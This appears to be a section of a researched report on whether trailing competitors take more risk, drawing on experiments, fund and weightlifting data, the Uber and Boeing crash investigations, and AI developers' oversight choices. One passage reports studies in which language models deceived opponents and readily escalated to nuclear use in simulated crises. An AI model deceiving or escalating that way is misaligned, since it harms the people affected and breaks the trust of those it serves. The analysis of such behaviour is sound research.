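In the first round, 65% of students with one rival and 80% of those with three rivals and no news of the winner placed a bet. Nobody had lost yet, so feeling behind can't explain those bets. In later rounds, students who had lost several times may have felt behind, even though each round started afresh. Eriksen and Kvaløy suggest that people associate winning with taking risks and so gamble in contests out of habit. They also found that contestants bet more after a winner finished with a high total, much as players in the AI race chose Unsafe after their rival did.

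When everyone gambles, we can tell whether falling behind increases risk-taking only by comparing followers with leaders. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012) made this comparison in an earlier experiment, *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*. They put 120 students into three-person contests of nine rounds, with a prize for the highest total and nothing for the others. Followers invested significantly more in a risky lottery than the front runner did, and they invested more the further behind they were.

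The lottery in that contest gained 17% of the stake on average, so the followers accepted more variance without giving up any of their expected result. The contest itself raised risk-taking when students chose their investment and saw the results every round. Contestants then invested 60 units out of 100 on average, compared with 49 among students who faced the same lottery but were paid for their own earnings. When students chose and saw results only every third round, contestants invested slightly less than those paid for their own earnings, 55 units compared with 59.

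More frequent decisions and news of rivals' results may therefore encourage contestants to take risks. But the difference between 55 and 60 units is small, and the version published in 2014 calls it only a tendency.

### Language models as contestants

If an AI system takes more risk when it is losing, a competitor that delegates decisions to it could end up gambling without any manager having chosen to. A system that played the same way at every score would instead remove the human habit of playing differently when behind. Which happens may depend on what the system learned in training and on how its instructions describe the situation.

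In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had language models play out simulated nuclear crises. According to the summary in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash all readily crossed nuclear thresholds in simulations that ran to more than 300 turns. They also deceived their opponents and reasoned about what those opponents were thinking.

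Every model crossed those thresholds, which is evidence that the models were generally willing to escalate. The tournament claim requires that a model escalate more readily when it is losing, and the crossings alone don't show whether that happened. If a model used nuclear weapons as often when winning as when losing, the simulation would resemble *No guts, no glory*, where people gambled without being behind.

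Earlier work gives some reason to expect that being ahead or behind affects how models behave. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* cites a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed significantly with the scenario. Payne has argued in a separate paper that prospect theory "emerges in large language models". Prospect theory holds that people judge results against a reference point and take more risk when they face a loss. A model with the same pattern might gamble when told that it is behind. But the pattern might not carry over from choosing between lotteries to managing a war, which is a more complex task.

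None of these findings establishes that an AI delegate gambles because it is behind. To test that, researchers would need to run the same model through the same crisis from both the stronger and the weaker position. Comparing the winners and losers of a contest between different models would be misleading, because a less capable model may both lose more often and make more erratic moves. The same problem arises with the badly run company, whose poor management causes it both to fall behind and to skip its reviews.

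Lee and Wang's contest would suit such a test because the best choice is known at every score. A model that calculates well would take the long shot when it was 4 points behind going into the last round, and the safe option when it was 1 point behind. A model that imitates the students would also take long shots after it was certain to lose, and would be slow to take them early in the contest.

The instructions matter too. A model told to win the contest should take the long shot when it is far enough behind, so the person who wrote the instruction is responsible for the gamble. If researchers told the model to earn as many points as possible and mentioned its rank only in passing, the long shot would be the wrong choice because it scores less on average. A model that switched to long shots anyway would be acting like the students in Gothenburg when they saw a ranking that did not affect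 their pay. A fund using such a model could hold riskier positions after a bad quarter, even though its manager had asked only for the best average return.

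## Records of funds, athletes and firms

The students and online volunteers in the experiments competed for small sums. Fund managers and professional athletes compete for their livelihoods, and records of their results go back decades. However, their ranks were not randomly assigned. A fund may be behind because it is badly run or because it has already taken a risk that failed, and either could affect how much risk it takes next.

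### Mutual funds at mid-year

Mutual funds suit the question because investors compare them by calendar year and move their money accordingly. In the data Chen and colleagues collected, funds that finished in the top 5% of their category grew by almost 12% over the following year from new money alone. Managers' pay usually depends on the size of the fund, so a manager in the middle of the rankings in June has a lot to gain from a strong second half of the year.

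Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested whether tournament incentives make losing fund managers gamble. They sorted 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991 into likely winners and likely losers for the year, then compared how each group's volatility, the standard deviation of a fund's returns, changed in the rest of the year. Mid-year losers tended to raise their volatility more than mid-year winners did. The difference grew as the industry expanded and investors paid more attention to performance. This supports the tournament explanation, because rank matters more to a manager when more investors are watching it.

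Chevalier and Ellison (1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, estimated how the flow of investors' money into and out of funds depended on performance between 1982 and 1992. The shape of this relationship determines whether a fund gains from taking risks. Suppose a fund would attract 10% more money if it finished five points higher, but lose only 2% if it finished five points lower. A bet with equal chances of either result would then bring in 4% on average. At another level of performance, a rise might attract little extra money and a fall might lose a lot, so the same bet would shrink the fund on average.

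Chevalier and Ellison then compared the shares that funds held in September with those they held in December, and found that funds had changed the riskiness of their portfolios in the direction the curve implied. Holdings are better evidence of a decision than returns are, since a volatile market can make a fund's returns more volatile even when its manager has done nothing. The result is about the shape of the curve rather than about being behind as such, because a fund that was behind had no reason to gamble if it was on a part of the curve where risk brought in no extra money.

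### Two problems of measurement

Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the comparison of winners and losers with daily returns instead of monthly ones. Half a year has only six monthly returns, and if returns follow a normal curve, a volatility estimate from six of them is typically off by about 30%, compared with about 6% for an estimate from 125 daily returns. In the daily data, losers did not tend to raise their risk relative to winners.

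Busse attributes the difference to autocorrelation, which here means that one day's return tends to resemble the previous day's. The resulting runs of good or bad days make monthly totals swing further. If the correlation between one day and the next rises from 0 to 0.1, monthly volatility goes up by about 10%, even though the daily swings are no larger. A researcher with only monthly data could easily mistake that increase for deliberate risk-taking.

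Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found a different problem, which he calls sorting bias. Researchers who sort funds by their first-half returns also unintentionally sort them by their first-half risk. Suppose the market rises by 10% in the first half of the year. Half of all funds move 1.2 times as much as the market, the other half move 0.8 times as much, and luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. About 69% of the funds in the top half by return will then come from the riskier group.

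Now suppose that in the second half every fund goes back to moving in line with the market, for reasons unrelated to its rank. Average risk falls among the winners and rises among the losers, as if the winners had become cautious and the losers had started gambling. If the market had fallen by 10% instead, most of the riskier funds would have been losers, and the same return to normal would have produced the opposite pattern. This could explain why researchers who studied different years reached different conclusions.

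After correcting for the bias, Schwarz still found evidence that managers who were behind at mid-year raised their risk in the second half. This better method gives the original finding some support, though Busse's daily data remain a reason for doubt. Karoui and Meier (2015) explain in *A note on sorting bias correction in regression-based mutual fund tournament tests* that Schwarz's criticism applies to regressions as well as simple tables of winners and losers, so more elaborate statistics do not automatically remove the bias.

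The behaviour may also have faded. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* reports that funds with poor results took more risk towards the end of the year before 2000 but not afterwards. It links the change to investors, who no longer rewarded top performance so disproportionately. If that is right, trailing funds took more risk while the reward for a high rank was large enough and stopped when it shrank. The tournament model would predict this for managers who also care about their absolute results.

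### Managers who fear dismissal

For a losing manager, a successful gamble might win back a bonus, but a failed one might lead to dismissal. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009) studied both incentives together in *Employment risk, compensation incentives, and managerial risk taking*. When the danger of dismissal mattered more than pay, managers who were behind at mid-year tended to reduce risk relative to the leaders. When jobs were safe, they followed the usual pattern and took more risk to catch up.

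According to the French newspaper Les Echos (2008), which described the same study, when share prices were rising, managers who had done badly took more risk in the second half of the year because they thought they were unlikely to lose their jobs over it and mainly wanted to recover their bonuses.

Sorting bias could produce much the same pattern, since it makes losers appear to take more risk after a rising market and less after a falling one. In Schwarz's corrected estimates, losing managers' behaviour did not depend on how the market had done in the first half. According to *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives*, losers shifted risk less when average performance was high and funds' results were close together. This also fits poorly with the job-security explanation, if managers feel safest when funds in general are doing well. Fear of dismissal may plausibly restrain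 followers, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears.

If the idea is correct, it matters for oversight. The manager in the two-fund example could be dismissed over a large loss on trades that nobody had reviewed, and might find the loss easier to defend if an analyst had approved them. So the manager could want to catch up and still keep the analyst.

### When the leader should gamble too

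The basic model has one leader and one follower, but a real fund has many rivals. Chen and colleagues show that this changes the leader's decision, because the leader has to beat whichever rival turns out to be luckiest. Suppose two followers are level with each other and each gambles with a spread of 15 points. Each gains nothing on average, but the better of their two results is an average gain of about 8.5 points, so a leader who is 5 points ahead is in effect behind.

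The leader's chance of winning against these two followers is:

| Lead in points | Leader takes no risk | Leader also takes a spread of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | 40% | 43% |
| 10 | 56% | 53% |
| 20 | 83% | 72% |

The leader should gamble if the lead is below about 8 points and play safe if it is larger. That threshold would rise to about 21 points against nine such followers, while any lead would be enough to play safe against only one. In a crowded contest, an observer might therefore see leaders and followers alike taking the greatest possible risk.

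Chen and colleagues also find that every competitor should take as much risk as it can from the start, when all are level. Whoever is ahead halfway through gains the option to stop gambling and protect the lead, and the chance to gain this option is one more reason to gamble early. The followers would lose by playing safe, so they keep gambling. In this model, then, only the leader may change its behaviour after the halfway point.

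Chen and colleagues contrast their model with Taylor's 2003 model, in which the fund that is ahead takes more risk than the one behind. Taylor's two funds each choose between a riskless investment and a risky one whose return depends on the market. The risky return is the same for both funds, so the game works like the earlier one between two competitors that share an AI model. The leader wins if both make the same choice, so it tries to match the follower. If the market is more likely to do well than badly, the leader invests in it more often than the follower, just as the leader in the AI game dropped review more often.

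In Chen and colleagues' model, followers take only risks that their rivals do not share, for example by buying unusual stocks, so that the leader cannot match them.

### What leading and trailing funds did

To test their model, Chen and colleagues used 58,419 yearly records of funds that invested in shares from 1999 to 2022. They compared each fund only with others of the same style, such as those that buy shares in small, fast-growing companies. This grouping produced 288 yearly contests. The leaders were the top fifth of each group at the end of June, and the followers were the bottom fifth. Daily returns gave a fairly precise measure of each fund's volatility before and after that date.

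In a typical year, funds in the middle of the table reduced their annualised volatility by 1.98 points in the second half. Leaders reduced theirs by 0.42 points more than the middle group did, and followers by 0.34 points more. On average, the reductions by leaders and followers differed by less than a tenth of a point, when the average fund's volatility was 20%. Followers became slightly more cautious relative to the middle group, which neither the basic model nor Chen and colleagues' own version predicts. Chen and colleagues suggest that these managers may have feared dismissal.

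The size of the lead made a bigger difference. This table shows how much funds near the top changed their volatility, in points, compared with funds in the middle. Each column measures their volatility from the start of a different month to the end of the year and compares it with their volatility in January to June:

| Rank just before that month | From July | From October | In December |
|---|---|---|---|
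| Top 5% | −1.90 | −2.13 | −2.27 |
| Next 5% | +0.01 | −0.80 | −1.14 |
| Next 10% | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.11 |

In July, only funds in the top 5% cut their risk noticeably. By December, funds just below them had done so too, perhaps because a smaller lead is safe when rivals have less time to catch up. The model predicts this pattern, which was similar after Chen and colleagues removed the effect of market-wide movements.

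Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect with a fund 10 points above the cut-off for the top fifth, which would lower its volatility by 6.31 points. Few funds are ever that far ahead. In June, the median leader was only 1.53 points above the cut-off, and the fund at the 95th percentile was 3.35 points above it. Moving from the median to the 95th percentile would reduce volatility by a little over 1 point.

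The volatility of both leading and trailing funds could have fallen without any manager choosing to take less risk. A fund whose returns vary widely is likely to be near the top or bottom of the table by June. Suppose that in the first half of the year half of all funds had a spread of 5 points and the other half had a spread of 15. Funds with the wider spread would then make up about 80% of the top fifth and about 80% of the bottom fifth. If unusually wide spreads tend not to last, volatility would fall in both groups in the second half of the year, and it would fall most among the funds with the most extreme returns.

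Chen and colleagues reply that this process should affect leaders and followers equally, but in their data, distance from the middle mattered much more for the leaders. The timing also suggests that the leaders' reduction was deliberate. Measured in December, their extra reduction was 0.82 points, about twice as large as from July, while the followers' was too small to distinguish from zero. Managers with a big lead probably do protect it. The followers' small reduction is harder to interpret, but nothing in these records suggests that they gambled more than the funds in the middle.

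If companies behaved like these funds, a leader might add reviews of its AI systems to protect its lead. It could then review its systems more thoroughly than its rivals did, even if the rivals had not become more reckless.

### Weightlifters and their announced weights

A weightlifter's announced weight is a direct record of the athlete's decision, whereas a fund's volatility depends on the market as well as the manager's decisions. Each athlete has three attempts at each of two lifts, and the best successful weight in each counts towards the final score. A heavier weight adds more to the score if the lift succeeds but makes failure more likely. Genakos and Pagliero collected the announcements and results of 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006.

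Lifters took more risk as they moved down from first to sixth place. A lifter in sixth place announced an estimated 1.8 kg or more above what the same lifter would have announced in first place, which is about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. A simpler estimation method puts the difference at 0.7 to 0.9 kg. Below sixth place the extra risk shrank, and from about 17th place down the announcements were no different from a leader's. This fits the example of the two funds, where a gamble helped the trailing fund most when that fund could still close the gap.

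The prizes seem to explain some of the differences between neighbouring places, which were largest between first and second (0.40 kg) and between third and fourth (0.24 kg). Fourth is the first place without a medal, so a lifter there has something to gain from a heavier weight and little to lose, while the lifter in third has a medal to protect.

Announced weights also depended on how close the nearest rivals were. Most lifters had close rivals both above and below them. Compared with this group, lifters who were close to the rival above but well clear of the one below announced 1.2 kg more, while those with a rival close behind and nobody within reach ahead announced 1.2 kg less. Pressure from behind alone therefore made lifters cautious, but they took more risk when more than half the field was within 10 kg of their own score.

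Weightlifting also helps to rule out two other explanations that are hard to exclude for funds and firms:

- Genakos and Pagliero can compare the same lifter at different ranks on the same day. On average, a lifter's best and worst positions during a competition were more than six places apart. Lack of ability or poor preparation therefore can't explain the result in the way that bad management could explain a trailing company's mistakes.
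- A heavier weight doesn't save any time, so a lifter who chooses it is not hurrying. It is a real gamble, because a lifter who disliked risk and cared only about the weight lifted would usually refuse the increase.

A researcher who counted failures would have wrongly concluded that lifters took more risk when they were leading. For a given weight, a lifter in sixth place was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than the same lifter in first place. The extra 1.8 kg that trailing lifters attempted lowered their chance of success by only about 2 points. Lifters therefore failed more often when they were leading, even though they chose lighter weights.

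Genakos and Pagliero think that pressure hurt the leaders' performance. Lifters' success rate at the same weight was also an average of 13 percentage points lower at the Olympics and World Championships than at the less prestigious European Championships. Tiredness seems a poor explanation, because the result hardly changed when Genakos and Pagliero accounted for how much each athlete had already tried to lift. Records of AI failures could mislead in a similar way. A leading company might have more accidents than its rivals because it uses AI for more tasks, even if it reviews each task more carefully.

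Choices about risk are visible in some other sports too. Genakos and Pagliero cite a 2005 study by Grund and Gürtler, which found that football teams were more likely to make a risky substitution when they were losing. As in weightlifting, any harm falls mostly on the side that took the risk. Sports records can therefore show that people who are behind often want more variance, but not whether they would accept the same gamble if it also endangered others.

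### From risk to unreviewed AI

Firms rarely leave records as clear as a weightlifter's. The chicken growers that Knoeber and Thurman studied come fairly close, since they were small businesses paid by rank. Genakos and Pagliero describe the study as finding some evidence that better growers had less volatile results. The tournament model predicts this pattern, but differences in competence could also produce it. A grower who looks after the birds badly may have worse and more erratic results without choosing to take more risk.

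None of these studies of funds, athletes and growers measures the use of AI or the amount of human review. Some of the software studies described earlier measure how often people review AI-written code, but they do not compare companies that are ahead with companies that are behind. The evidence therefore does not show whether followers drop oversight of AI, or whether they do so more than leaders.

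Figures on AI adoption alone would not settle it. Suppose that a survey covers 100 leading firms and 100 trailing ones, with these invented results:

| | Leading firms | Trailing firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI for some decisions | 60 | 40 |
| Use it with human review | 54 | 30 |
| Use it without human review | 6 | 10 |

A larger share of leaders than of trailing firms use AI, perhaps because they can more easily afford it. But trailing firms are more likely to use it without review. Among firms that use AI, 25% of trailing firms do so without review, compared with 10% of leaders. Looking only at the first row could make leaders appear to take the greater risk. The opposite could also happen if trailing firms adopted AI faster than leaders to cut costs but still reviewed everything it did.

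Even the last row of the table would not prove that being behind caused firms to drop review. AI may change a firm's rank, so a firm that was trailing when it dropped review might be leading by the time of the survey. A careful study would record each firm's rank first and then track whether its use of review changed. Like the weightlifting study, it would compare the same firm when it was ahead and when it was behind. It would also need data on whether the firm was missing its own targets, since managers may respond to those instead of to their rivals.

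For funds, the nearest equivalent of the weightlifter's announcement would be a log of which AI proposals a person had checked before the trade. Volatility and holdings would not be enough, because a fund's volatility can rise with the market's, and its holdings show what it bought but not who approved the purchase. Software companies already keep similar records of code review, which He and colleagues used. With such records from several competing companies, and their ranks at the time, researchers could compare followers with leaders directly.

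## Accident investigations of companies that automated while behind

After a fatal accident, investigators can interview a company's staff and obtain its internal documents, so they often learn which safeguards it had removed. Two American investigations are especially detailed. One concerned a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, and the other concerned two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Four questions apply to each company:

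1. Was it behind, and did its managers know?
2. What did it automate?
3. Which check did it remove or weaken?
4. Does any evidence connect that change to the race?

### Uber's self-driving test cars

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed an operator to sit in the driver's seat and take over when necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her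 as a pedestrian. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react.

Uber was far behind Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo's project began in 2009 and Uber's in about 2016, the New York Times reporter Daisuke Wakabayashi told Cheddar. His newspaper had obtained internal documents showing that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between operator interventions. Waymo's cars in California averaged about 5,600 miles, 12 News reported. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, managed 1,250 miles there, according to an Ars Technica article quoted by The Lowdown Blog (2018). The companies drove on different roads, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but roads alone are unlikely to explain a more than 400-fold difference between Waymo and Uber.

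Uber's managers knew they were behind. Travis Kalanick, then the chief executive, said the company's survival depended on self-driving cars and resented trailing Waymo, according to ABS-CBN's *Uber vs Google*. In 2016 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had left Google, texted him that second place is "first loser", and Kalanick agreed. Levandowski later wrote that they should "take all the shortcuts we can find", according to CBS News' *Ex-Uber CEO Weaves Tale Of Google Betrayal In Legal Battle*, a report from the trial in which Waymo accused Uber of stealing trade secrets.

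These texts are good evidence that Uber's leaders saw a race, but weaker evidence about safety. The shortcuts they mention may have had nothing to do with testing. Uber also fired Levandowski in May 2017, and Kalanick stepped down a month later, before the company made its most important change to how it tested its cars.

Uber made that change in September and October 2017. Until then, each test car carried two people, one watching the road and the other noting the system's mistakes on a laptop. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. Uber told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more test vehicles. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that some employees had raised safety concerns.

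Other safeguards were also missing or weak:

- **Factory braking.** The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way of choosing between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its braking would have avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed of impact to below 10 mph in the other three.
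- **Uber's own braking.** To avoid stopping for false alarms, Uber's system waited a second before braking hard in an emergency. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash, the system did not use it to make the crash less severe.
- **Monitoring of operators.** A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. They did know that phones were a problem, because between April 2017 and February 2018 they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule.

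The official reason for removing the second operator fits a company that wants to catch up, because Uber could put up to twice as many cars on the road with the same number of staff and collect data faster. But wanting to move faster is different from wanting less predictable results, and a company in the lead could have wanted the extra cars too. None of the NTSB's 19 findings mentions Waymo or competition. The board blamed an inadequate safety culture at a unit that had over 1,000 employees but no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

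Press reports suggest another motive, from inside the company. Kalanick's successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the self-driving unit. According to the New York Times article quoted by Boing Boing (2018), the Arizona team saw his planned visit as critical and wanted to give him a ride without human intervention. Employees told Business Insider that the unit had turned off emergency braking features partly to impress him. If they were right, the team was trying to save itself as much as to beat Waymo. March and Shapira's model would predict that managers focused on survival act cautiously, but this team could survive only by showing progress.

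Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, blamed complacency. In a statement attached to the report, he wrote that Uber had dropped the observer because the tests were going so well. This is hard to reconcile with the internal documents. The operator had completed the 11.2-mile test route 73 times with the system driving, about 820 miles in total. At one intervention every 13 miles, she would have had to take over about 60 times. The system may have performed better on this route, which Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times, than elsewhere. Whether the managers were overconfident or in a hurry matters for the tournament account, because a company that thinks its cars are doing well has no reason to feel desperate.

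### Boeing's 737 MAX

The software central to both Boeing crashes followed fixed rules, so the case involves automation but not AI. It is still relevant because Boeing gave that software control over something pilots would otherwise have done themselves, and a congressional committee examined why.

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its short-haul airliner with more fuel-efficient engines. Within about six months, airlines had ordered or committed to buy more than 1,000. In July 2011 American Airlines, a major Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but in August it committed to putting new engines on the existing 737. Boeing knew it was behind in this part of the market, but it had years of orders to fill and was in no danger of failing.

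Boeing put new engines on an old aircraft, which it understood better and could deliver sooner than a new design. A new design might have beaten the A320neo, or it might have arrived years late and far over budget. Boeing's choice of the more predictable option is much as Staw, Sandelands and Dutton would expect of an organisation under threat. If being behind led to the crashes, it did so by making Boeing hurry and economise rather than seek more risk.

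The 737 MAX's new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down without pilot input. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in two crashes a false reading made it push the nose down repeatedly. The first killed 189 people in October 2018 and the second killed 157 in March 2019, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

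Boeing weakened the human check on MCAS by not telling pilots about it. The House Transportation Committee concluded that the company had concealed crucial information about the system from pilots, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* explains that Boeing nevertheless relied on pilots to correct any malfunction. Business Jet Traveler adds that Boeing made faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond.

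The FAA's oversight was also weak. It allowed Boeing employees to do some of the work of certifying the aircraft, which gave them a conflict of interest. But the FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades before the A320neo existed, so the race with Airbus can't explain why Boeing had this authority and could at most explain how Boeing used it.

The connection to the race is clearer than in Uber's case. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) has a section headed "Competitive Pressure", and JURIST lists production pressures first among the five main factors the committee identified. Pilot training offers a more specific link. The MAX would be cheaper for airlines to introduce if their 737 pilots didn't need simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its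 pilots did need it. Telling pilots about MCAS would have made it harder to argue that they didn't need this training.

Still, production pressure isn't unique to followers. A manufacturer that is comfortably ahead, with a long list of orders, also loses money when deliveries are late. The committee's majority-party staff wrote the report, and even they denied that the crashes were the result of a "singular failure, technical mistake or mismanaged event", in a passage quoted in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020).

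The tournament model also requires managers to gamble knowingly, and it is doubtful that Boeing's did. If Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly correct any fault in MCAS, it would have expected almost no extra risk of a crash. The crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars, a penalty that might deter a company that knows it is gambling but can't deter one that has badly underestimated the chance of a crash.

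### Robotaxis since 2023

It can be hard to say which company is behind. In August 2023 California regulators allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, and neither had an obvious lead there. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in the city and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, but then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

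A person in the driver's seat might have realised that she was under the car. But Waymo, the leader, also ran cars without drivers, so removing the driver doesn't distinguish Cruise, the follower, from Waymo. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

By 2026 Waymo was clearly ahead of Tesla, and it had also gone further in removing human supervisors from its cars. Waymo says its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by the end of July, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*. Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that Tesla's cars in Austin, Texas, appeared to be running without supervision by August. All of Tesla's robotaxis in California still had safety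 drivers.

Tesla has been cautious in other ways. In October it extended its evening service in Austin by only an hour, to 11 p.m. Elon Musk said the company was still working on avoiding pets that are hard to see in the dark. Tesla's robotaxis also stay off motorways, according to *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, from the Turkish technology site Webtekno.

Tesla has partly replaced the person in the car with remote operators who can drive it. Five of its 36 reported robotaxi incidents happened after a remote operator had taken control, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*, which relays an analysis by the news site Electrek. The car was moving at 9 mph or less in the four of these incidents for which the article gives a speed. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its remote staff only advise the car, which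 can reject their advice. Tesla doesn't publish how often its operators step in, so outsiders can't tell whether remote control prevents more crashes than it causes.

Crash counts are weak evidence of which company takes more risk. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in the first nine months or so of 2026. But it was putting more cars on the road, and 82 of the 2026 crashes happened while its car was stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The newspaper also describes three fatal crashes in different cities, none of which appeared to be Waymo's fault. Tesla has reported far fewer incidents, 43 by Webtekno's later count, at a median speed of about 1 mph. Motorhead's more critical *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxi crashes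 have recently risen faster than the miles its cars drive.

A follower may still take a bigger risk than the leader when it makes the same decision, because it usually has less evidence about its own cars. Suppose human drivers have a serious crash every 50,000 miles on average. Cars that were no safer would still have a 37% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a serious crash, and a 5% chance of covering 150,000. Test miles with a safety driver on board may not predict how the cars perform alone. A company that removes the drivers from a small fleet therefore knows less about what will happen than a company that removes them from a large fleet, even if both are equally careful and neither is thinking about its rank.

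### Choosing cases by their outcome

Uber and Boeing attracted investigators because people died. The investigations therefore leave out followers that kept their safeguards, and followers that dropped them and were lucky. They also leave out leaders that did either. An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that an industry has 1,000 followers and 1,000 leaders, and that both groups behave identically:

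| In each group | Dropped a check | Kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 300 | 700 |
| Chance of a serious accident | 5% | 1% |
| Expected accidents | 15 | 7 |

Anyone who studied only the followers' accidents would find that 15 of the 22 companies had dropped a check. The proportion would be the same in the leaders' accidents, so it would not show that being behind makes companies reckless. Accident investigations would also leave out the other 285 followers that dropped a check.

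Studying the leaders' accidents as well would help. If 600 followers had dropped a check instead of 300, those companies would account for 30 of the 34 accidents among followers, or 88%, while companies that dropped a check would account for 68% of accidents among leaders. But detecting that difference reliably would take dozens of accidents, and only a few companies that automated while behind have been investigated in detail.

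The evidence about motives is just as uneven. Uber managers' messages about the race became public because Waymo sued the company, but they don't point to one main rival. Levandowski called the contest with Google a "zero sum game", yet he and Kalanick discussed Tesla most often, according to Harris's *Travis Kalanick’s and Anthony Levandowski’s Texts Tell the Tale*. Google was the leader, and its documents could sound aggressive too. CBS News described internal Google plans to "consume" all of Uber's profits by 2025, which helped Uber's lawyers at the trial.

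Cost-cutting would produce similar evidence. Employers also give two people's work to one person to save money, and manufacturers avoid extra training for the same reason. Uber was losing a lot of money and hoped that self-driving cars would remove the cost of paying drivers. It would have had that reason to hurry even if no other company had been developing them.

Cruise is a counterexample. It was also well behind Waymo in the early 2018 figures, with less than a quarter as many miles between interventions. Yet Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise used two safety drivers in each test car, whereas Uber chose to use one. The comparison is imperfect because Cruise was much closer to Waymo than Uber was, and the article appeared after the Tempe crash, which may have made Cruise more careful.

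Uber's later conduct is a better comparison because it involves the same company. It stopped testing on public roads for nine months after the crash, which is unlikely to have helped it catch up. When it resumed in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera that sounded an alert when the driver looked away. It changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It also limited its cars to 25 mph and, at the time of the NTSB's report, to a one-mile loop near its headquarters in Pittsburgh. Uber was still behind, but its managers had now seen a failure lead to a death, a suspension in Arizona and a federal investigation.

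## What AI developers did when they were behind and when they were ahead

Uber was behind both before and after the crash, so its record can't show how it would have behaved in the lead. The companies that build large AI models have changed places several times since 2022 and date their safety policies, which makes it possible to compare some changes in oversight with a company's standing at the time. The comparison is rough because the best of these companies are often only months apart, and a company can be behind in one market while dominating another.

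### Google in 2023 and Meta in 2025

When OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had built similar systems but had not opened one to the general public. In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted when releasing AI. A "green lane" would also shorten reviews of whether a product was fair and ethical. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, a few weeks later. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

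This is close to what the claim predicts. A company known for its caution fell behind, and within two months it was reconsidering how much risk to take. But Google was behind only in chatbots. It still led in search, handling the great majority of the world's internet searches, and ChatGPT worried it mainly because people might use a chatbot instead. Hurrying out its own chatbot therefore resembles the leading sailing crew that turns whenever its rival turns. The green lane also increased speed more than variance.

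Meta's case involves AI more directly. NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk reviews. Until then, staff had judged whether a change to an app such as Instagram might breach users' privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones. But documents NPR had seen showed that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

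Meta was behind in AI models when it planned to replace human oversight with AI. Its Llama 4 models, released the month before, had disappointed many of the programmers who tried them. But the reviews it planned to hand to AI covered its social media apps, which were among the most popular in the world, and saving reviewers' time appeals to companies whether they are ahead or behind.

How much risk the plan added depends on how many of the serious problems are in the tenth of changes that people still review. If nine in ten are, the AI system decides alone on one serious problem in ten. If the problems are spread evenly across all changes, it decides alone on nine in ten. Outsiders don't know which is closer to the truth.

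### Safety rules that depend on rivals

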